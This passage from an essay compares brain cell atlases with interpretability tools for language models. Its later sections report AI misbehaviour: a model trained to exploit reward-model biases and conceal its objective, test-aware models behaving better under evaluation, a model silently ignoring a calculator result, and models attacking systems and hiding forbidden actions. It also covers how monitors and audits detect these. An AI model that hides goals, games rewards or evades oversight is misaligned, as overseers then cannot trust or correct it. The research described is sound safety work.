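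The second figure, 73%, suggests that the virus labels basket cells as well as chandelier cells. All basket cells express *Pvalb*, but only about half of chandelier cells do, so a virus that labelled only chandelier cells would score about 50%. Furlanis and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and 40% of the labelled cells also expressed a gene typical of basket cells. The virus clearly does reach chandelier cells, because the labelled axons form the clusters of endings that distinguish those cells.

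### How specific the new viruses are

Furlanis and colleagues' work was part of the Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access, a programme that the NIH BRAIN Initiative has funded since 2021. On 21 May 2025, its researchers published eight papers. NIH's *Scientists design gene delivery systems for cells in the brain* (2025) describes dozens of delivery systems, including some for the spinal neurons that die in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and software that predicts which stretches of DNA will work as enhancers. Other laboratories can order the viruses from Addgene, a non-profit supplier. *A suite of enhancer AAVs and transgenic mouse lines* (2025) reports the biggest collection, with more than 1,000 enhancer viruses and 15 new lines of genetically modified mice, covering most subclasses of cells in the cortex.

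Scientific American's *Engineered Viruses Make Neurons Glow and Treat Brain Disease* describes the 1,000 viruses as targeting specific cell types, but most of them probably don't do so cleanly. Johansen, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Methods for the Prediction of Cell Type-Specific Enhancers*, report that about 30% of an earlier batch of 825 succeeded. They give a breakdown for 677 of these, based on what researchers saw in the mouse cortex:

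| Cells labelled | Viruses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the intended type | 202 | 30% |
| The intended type and others | 100 | 15% |
| Only other types | 96 | 14% |
| None | 279 | 41% |

On re-examination, 52 of the viruses that had seemed to do nothing weakly labelled the intended type. Counting these as successes raises the share to about 38%.

The intended types were also broad, since the researchers designed each of the 677 viruses for one of 19 subclasses rather than for one of the much narrower clusters. In The Transmitter's *Expanding set of viral tools targets almost any brain cell type*, the neurobiologist Botond Roska, who was not involved, credits the Allen Institute with viruses that target almost any cell type in any region. That description is fair only if "cell type" means something close to a subclass.

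The 677 results came from a study of whether computational methods could predict which enhancers would work. Five teams ranked candidate enhancers using data on gene expression, open DNA and other properties of nuclei from four species. The best predictor was whether the candidate's DNA was open specifically in the target cell type. Adding data on DNA folding or data from other primates made the rankings worse. The winning method reached an F1 score of only 0.41. Atlas data can narrow the search considerably, but researchers still have to test the candidates in animals.

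Viruses selected this way can be very specific. *Enhancer AAV toolbox for accessing and perturbing striatal cell types and circuits* (Hunker, Wirthlin and colleagues, 2024) describes 48 chosen for the striatum. Twenty of them label medium spiny neurons in general, 12 label one of their two main kinds, and 16 label rarer neurons. The viruses' specificity averaged 88%, as measured by staining for marker proteins, detecting marker RNA in slices, and sequencing labelled cells and identifying them with MapMyCells.

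Comparison with the atlas was especially helpful for a rare kind of inhibitory neuron called Pvalb-Pthlh. Staining for the Pvalb protein gave a specificity of 66%, but sequencing gave 92%. Not every neuron of this kind makes the protein, so staining missed some correctly labelled cells, which lowered the measured specificity. MapMyCells compares many genes, so it doesn't depend on a single marker.

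Most of the mouse viruses also work in macaques and in human tissue removed during brain surgery, according to The Transmitter. Tools that rely on genetically modified mice can't be used in either. The article also describes an unpublished treatment for mice with a form of Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy caused by mutations in *SCN1A*, a gene that inhibitory neurons need. The gene is too big for one virus, so researchers split it between two, both with an enhancer for inhibitory neurons. All the treated mice survived to adulthood, whereas untreated mice usually die young. The enhancer targeted the gene to the right cells, but the researchers already knew from genetics which gene was faulty and which cells needed it.

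A virus reaches some cells of its target type and misses others, which can make an experiment ambiguous. The computational biologist Andreas Pfenning gives the example of a virus that inhibits one type of cell and reduces a behaviour by half. The remaining half could come from cells that the virus missed or from a different circuit. In genetically modified mice, every cell carries the added gene, so this problem is smaller.

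### Which neurons die first in Alzheimer's disease

In Alzheimer's disease, abnormal proteins build up in a fairly regular sequence, but it was much less clear which kinds of neuron die and when. *Integrated multimodal cell atlas of Alzheimer’s disease*, the main paper of the Seattle Alzheimer's Disease Brain Cell Atlas, examined this in 84 brain donors, 51 women and 33 men, with an average age at death of 88. The tissue came from the middle temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain.

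Nobody can sample one person's cortex again and again as the disease advances. Instead, the researchers measured the amount of damage and abnormal protein in each donor's tissue and used it to place the donors along a single scale, from the least to the most advanced disease. They identified the cells with reference atlases from the BRAIN Initiative and looked at how the mix of types changed along the scale. The changes fell into two phases:

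| | Early phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal protein and damage | Increase slowly | Increase exponentially |
| Neurons lost | Inhibitory neurons with somatostatin | Excitatory neurons, and inhibitory neurons that express *Pvalb* or *Vip* |

In the early phase, microglia were also inflamed, astrocytes had changed in response to the disease, and precursor cells seemed to be trying to repair the insulation around nerve fibres. According to a 2023 preprint of the study, the excitatory neurons lost late are in the upper layers of the cortex and connect to other parts of it. The researchers found the same pattern in data from other major studies of the disease. *An integrated, multiregional, and multimodal cell atlas of Alzheimer's disease* (Travaglini, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extends the project to several brain regions.

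One family of inhibitory neurons declines early and two others decline late. Counting all inhibitory neurons together would have hidden this order. Shared names matter too, because researchers can confirm a loss in another group of patients only if they can find the same neurons there.

The order comes from comparing different people, so it depends on most of them having been on a similar path. It also relies on proportions, which can mislead. Suppose 10 of every 100 neurons contain somatostatin. If 5 of those 10 die, their share falls to 5.3%. If 30 other neurons die instead, the share rises to 14%, even though none of the somatostatin neurons have died. The death of other neurons therefore can't explain the early fall in the somatostatin share, but it could partly hide later losses, when several types are dying at once. As with the blinded mice, some neurons may also have changed their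 gene expression enough for the software to assign them to another type.

The study doesn't establish whether losing somatostatin neurons helps cause the later damage or is just an early symptom. To find out, researchers could silence these neurons in an animal and see whether other neurons are damaged. Mice are a poor choice because, as The Transmitter notes, they don't naturally develop the plaques and tangles of Alzheimer's disease. Enhancer viruses that work in other species could therefore be valuable.

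### The radio and the microprocessor

Researchers can know which neurons die without knowing what those neurons do. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made a more general version of this point well before the first brain-wide cell atlases. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet the more facts they collected, the less they seemed to understand.

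Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They know only that it should play music. They buy many identical radios, open them and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. One researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, then discovers that the wire is the only link between a long metal object and the rest of the radio. The object becomes known as the Most Important Component. Another laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and a long dispute begins. Eventually the biologists catalogue every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part.

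With this catalogue, biologists can fix a radio if one part has visibly burnt out. They probably can't fix one whose parts are out of tune, because the fault doesn't change how the parts look or connect, but a trained repairman could. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Engineers describe a radio with standard symbols and quantities, such as each capacitor's capacitance, from which they can calculate what the circuit will do. A cell taxonomy gives laboratories standard names, but it does not describe each cell in terms that would let anyone calculate what a circuit will do.

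Lazebnik's radio is a thought experiment, in which Lazebnik chose to have the biologists fail. Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple I computer. Other people had already photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it running video games, record every transistor and destroy any of them. They applied common neuroscience methods while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then compared the results with what engineers know about the design.

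| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specialized for a game; each helps with simple operations such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few followed brightness closely | The ones that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting brightness |
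| Average the activity in each area of the chip | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms are a by-product |
| Describe all the activity as a sum of six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | Correct, but it doesn't explain how the chip processes information |

One study tried to sort a computer chip's transistors into types by their connections. The algorithm returned several neat groups with distinct locations and roles, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups reflected how the designers had wired identical transistors together.

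Jonas and Kording found real patterns with nearly every method, but none led them to the explanation students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out on numbers held in registers. They conclude that methods of analysis limit neuroscience at least as much as data does.

The chip may be an unfair test in some ways. The games never got beyond starting up, so large parts of the chip's behaviour were missing. Jonas and Kording also accept that brains and processors differ greatly. Neurons, unlike the chip's transistors, come in types with different chemistry, so sorting them should reveal more. But Jonas and Kording had a complete parts list, wiring diagram and set of recordings for the chip. If these were not enough to explain 3,510 transistors, a list of cell types can't be enough to explain a brain.

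### Atlases as infrastructure

An atlas is infrastructure, like a reference genome, and should be judged by what other people can do with it. The human genome sequence gave geneticists a standard to compare new DNA with, so they could say exactly where a patient's DNA differed and find the same place in other patients, although it did not explain how a body develops or why people fall ill. MapMyCells similarly lets researchers compare new cells with an atlas. Yao and colleagues evidently intended this kind of use, since they released their mouse atlas with a public website for looking up cell types, code for working with the data and a forum for users.

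Jonas and Kording's study supports this reply. Nobody could have simulated the chip without the list of transistors and connections, and they call the wiring diagram a crucial first step. They object to the expectation that enough data will lead to explanations.

A brain cell atlas is more like the list of genes that biologists drew up from the genome sequence, and have had to revise many times, than like the sequence itself. A stretch of DNA has a fixed place on a chromosome, but the border between two clusters of cells can depend on a threshold that researchers chose.

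### The two pathways of the striatum

A circuit in the striatum illustrates what is needed to find out what a cell type does. About 95% of the striatum's neurons are medium spiny neurons. Roughly half have the D1 dopamine receptor and half have D2, and the two groups send their axons to different places.

Anatomists knew this wiring long before single-cell sequencing, and it suggested that activating D1 and D2 neurons would have opposite effects on movement. The output neurons of the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the brain areas that start movements. D1 neurons inhibit these output neurons directly, which should release movement. D2 neurons act on them through several intermediate steps, whose combined effect should be to suppress movement.

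To test the hypothesis, researchers had to target one kind of neuron at a time, which Hunker and colleagues say genetically modified mice made possible. In 2010, Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues used such mice to make each kind respond to light. Activating the D1 neurons made the mice move more, and activating the D2 neurons made them freeze more often. Activating D1 neurons also restored movement in mice that had lost the dopamine supply to the striatum, as people do in Parkinson's disease.

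These experiments succeeded where destroying single transistors failed, largely because the researchers had a hypothesis that predicted opposite results for two defined groups. Jonas and Kording write that destroying transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time.

The experiments needed only two receptor genes and a wiring diagram, not an atlas with thousands of clusters. Atlases have since made the same neurons easier to reach. Hunker and colleagues targeted D1 neurons in mice with an enhancer virus and altered the animals' behaviour by using light on those neurons. They also showed that some of their viruses work in rats and macaques. *A Toolkit for Targeted Neuromodulation of Striatal Direct Pathway Neurons* reports restoring movement in mice with Parkinson-like symptoms. That work began with the Allen Brain Atlas, an older map of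 where each gene is active, which led to the gene *RGS9* and four candidate enhancers near it.

The basal ganglia atlas divides human medium spiny neurons into 130 clusters, while the classic experiments divided mouse neurons of this type into two groups. To find out what a cluster does, researchers would need a virus specific enough to target it and a prediction, probably based on its wiring, about what should happen when they switch it on.

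## What feature dictionaries make possible

Switching on one type of neuron takes a suitable enhancer, a virus and several weeks, but a researcher can switch on a latent in seconds. Dictionaries are therefore much easier to use in experiments than cell atlases, but there are also more alternatives to them. Researchers can often change or monitor a model with a simpler tool, so they have to compare the dictionary with that tool.

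### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. Suppose that a latent with direction *d* has strength *f* on the current token, and that researchers want it to have strength *t*. They replace the activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + (*t* − *f*)*d*

and let the later layers continue from there. If *f* is 2 and *t* is 10, they add 8 times the direction. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

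In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version, Golden Gate Claude, for a day, and it brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. This was good evidence that the model's later layers use the latent's direction. It also showed that steering hard enough to change a model's behaviour can make its answers worse in other ways.

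Some latents steer a model much better than others. A short study in Anthropic's May 2026 research notes reports that a latent's connections to later parts of the model help predict how well it will steer.

Steering is also useful in safety testing. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so a good result is hard to trust. Anthropic used steering to counter this "evaluation awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda calls that work influential in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and gives it as a motivating example for a more practical kind of interpretability.

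But this kind of steering doesn't require a dictionary. For an audit of the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers wrote two matching prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested, and used the difference between the resulting activations as their direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three tests that the unsteered model had shown signs of recognizing as tests, the model mentioned being tested less often as the researchers subtracted more of this direction.

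### From Dallas to Austin

A list of latents, like a list of cell types, leaves out how the entries interact. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to map those interactions for one prompt at a time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described it as a follow-up to the research behind Golden Gate Claude.

In the simplest case they describe, Lindsey and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly completes it with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

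To find out, the researchers followed the method in *Circuit Tracing* and built a replacement model, a copy of the original in which a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents replaces the MLPs. Error terms make up for any difference between the transcoder's output and the original's on this prompt. The copy reuses the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these patterns fixed, each latent's score is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

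An attribution graph uses arrows to show how much latents contribute to one another. Suppose the latent "say Austin" gains 0.5 for each unit of "Texas" or "say a capital". If "Texas" has strength 4, "say a capital" has strength 3 and the error terms add 0.5, the score for "say Austin" is 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4, and half of it comes from "Texas". Software removes the least important arrows, and researchers group latents with related meanings by hand.

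The graph for this prompt had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from there, together with "capital", to "Austin". It also had a shortcut that bypassed "Texas". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers then tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited groups of latents by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength:

| Change | Effect on other latents | Model's answer |
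|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens; "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | "say Austin" weakens | Something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | | "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers took the California latents from a version of the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This result is the most convincing because the two-step account predicts one particular wrong answer, which would not be expected if the model had memorized a sentence about Dallas. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. They rely most on changes in the model's answers, since some of the effects on other latents follow automatically from the experimental setup.

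Tests like these are needed because plausible explanations are easy to produce. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses can produce equally plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. The Dallas experiment did this to some extent, with memorization as the alternative.

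Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from circuit tracing for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined from the model, they found latents for a planned rhyme before the line began. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a latent for the word.

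The original graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they could not show why the model used information from one token when processing another. A later extension from Anthropic adds this explanation, and it confirmed some hypotheses that the researchers couldn't check in 2025.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known test of feature dictionaries in an audit used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained the model to exploit errors in its reward model, a second network that scores answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a more harmful aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained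 the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

Four teams who didn't know the objective had up to three days to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. Since the successful teams had several tools, the result doesn't show how much the dictionaries contributed.

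A later Anthropic study, summarized by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, gave the same task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed when the dictionary's training data left those documents out. The useful dictionary may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text.

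Anthropic also uses dictionaries when it assesses its commercial models. According to Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying, then look for important latents active in it. Some of these represent general tendencies, such as distress or evaluation awareness. The researchers can then monitor other transcripts for the same latents or use them in an attribution graph. For the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, they compared prompts that differed in a relevant way to pick out groups of latents worth studying.

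The main problem is the number of latent activations to interpret. An answer of 500 tokens with 64 active latents on each has 32,000, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Turn-averaged autoencoders reduce the number to 64 in this example by averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of the conversation before encoding them.

In one test, a model answered "95" when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary latents concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the turn-averaged latents to be the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% using ordinary latents, which often identify specific words.

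### When a simpler method works better

The usual simple way to detect something in a model's activations is a linear probe. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and find weights *w* and a constant *c* such that

*w*·*x* + *c*

is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the others. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary is active under a condition of the same form, because its encoder also computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. On the labelled examples themselves, the most accurate possible probe therefore can't do worse than any single latent. A dictionary can still win on new examples, if there are too few labels to fit a good probe or if the new examples differ from the old ones.

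In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse-autoencoder latents with ordinary probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that the ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. No single latent could fit even the training examples well. A probe that used about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the new kinds of request. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed about half of that gap.

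The team also trained ordinary probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and these did worse on the new requests too. This suggests that the dictionary failed to reconstruct some of the information needed to recognize harmful intent.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that might favour dictionaries. They used 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about text, and made the task harder by limiting the number of examples, making one answer rare, adding wrong labels or testing on a different kind of text. Probes built from latents sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual data sets. However, adding latents gave no consistent gain to someone who already had several standard methods and chose among them using held-out examples. Latents also seemed useful for finding mislabelled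 data and misleading correlations, but simple methods worked about as well.

AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests both detection and steering, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts come from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a 0 for any of them scores 0. For example, a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge would score 0 if the user had asked about tax.

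On this scale, asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.9 on average, fine-tuning methods came second, and steering with latents scored less than 0.2. For detection, one of the best methods subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for latents and 50% for guessing. Some of the latents probably did badly because their labels were wrong, but anyone who chooses a latent by its label has the same problem.

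### Known and unknown concepts

In all three comparisons, researchers named the concept in advance. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), argues that this explains the disappointing results. Researchers can't collect labelled examples of a concept they haven't thought of, but they can search the thousands of candidates in a dictionary.

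Some of the best evidence comes from text analysis. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize pieces of text. They selected latents that predicted an outcome, such as which of two headlines would attract more readers. They had a language model describe each latent, then checked whether the descriptions still predicted the outcome on new text. On real data, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods, and it used a tenth or less of the computing of recent methods based on language models. These are discoveries about headlines, however, and discovering something about a model is a further step.

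OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* examines why a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as incorrect health advice, can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared the latents' activity before and after the fine-tuning and looked at those that had increased most. One was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better. The researchers could have built a probe for this "toxic persona" once they knew about it, but they used the dictionary to find it.

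Results from the model with the secret objective support the argument less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, various combinations of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. A dictionary trained on general text did not reliably help in any combination. It had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them, that reward models have known biases. A dictionary can suggest an unknown concept only if it has a latent for that concept, and the concepts that matter in an audit may be rare in its training data.

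### Putting activations into words

A different tool did help the agent. A natural language autoencoder also compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but its compressed form is a piece of text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. If the description is *z* and the reconstructor's output is *R*(*z*), training tries to minimize the average of

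‖*x* − *R*(*z*)‖².

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* uses reconstruction to assess descriptions of activations, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so nobody can grade a description directly. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the right information. Older tools such as *LatentQA* train a model to answer questions about activations. That training requires examples with known answers, and an auditor using the tool has to think of the question.

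Nothing in the formula requires *z* to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalizing large departures from the verbalizer's earlier way of writing. After the first stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

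| | Sparse autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an activation | Strengths of a few latents from a fixed list | A short text |
| How people read it | Through labels and examples | Directly |
| Typical problem | A missing latent or a bad label | A false statement |
| Work for each activation | A few simple calculations | Writing about 500 tokens |

Text descriptions can also express relations that a list of latents leaves open. Latents for "Russian", "user" and "language" don't specify who speaks which language. This mattered when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. One such question mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian after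 the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

Researchers can also use the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a poem, a description suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, although some of the lines were odd.

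In the audit of the model with the secret objective, agents with this tool could identify the root cause without access to training data. Some descriptions named the invented Oxford study, which was absent from the text used to train the autoencoder. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had inherited whatever that model learned about the study. The tool didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. It also gave no benefit when the agent could search just the early training data, because the agent then found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

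A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. Researchers can only check claims about the text that the model read. They have no independent record for checking a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

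Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether such statements became more common when they should. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. Only 4% of ordinary coding sessions were counted, and those sessions were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being in a test. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions track something real, though the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

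### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work by breaking them into components. The team now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is tractable.

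The change also reflects what newer models can do. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, which works less well when the model does more of its reasoning internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to each incident, and they can make progress without a complete list of the model's features.

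Dictionaries are still useful in this work, partly because they take little compute to run. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript in words would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. A sparse autoencoder or a probe could process far more text. It is also less likely to introduce unsupported claims, because it applies a simple calculation to the activation, whereas a verbalizer is a language model that might add its own inferences. And a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

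The two tools can also check each other. During the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The text descriptions quickly suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Tracing the causes through latents in an attribution graph supported this explanation. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem and influenced the final answer more than the calculator's result did.

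Other researchers are developing ways to read a model without either tool. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic improved in October 2026, estimates how activations at a middle layer affect the model's later output and uses this to read out the concepts they represent. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questions the main reason for building dictionaries. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay that described the neuron for cats and cars, but now argues that the field misread such neurons as evidence of superposition. In the image network that the essay studied, almost no neurons in the last layer had a clear meaning. With later improvements in network design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% do. Cammarata reports that most neurons in language models are understandable too, but presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could list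 a model's own neurons, which are as easy to count as cells.
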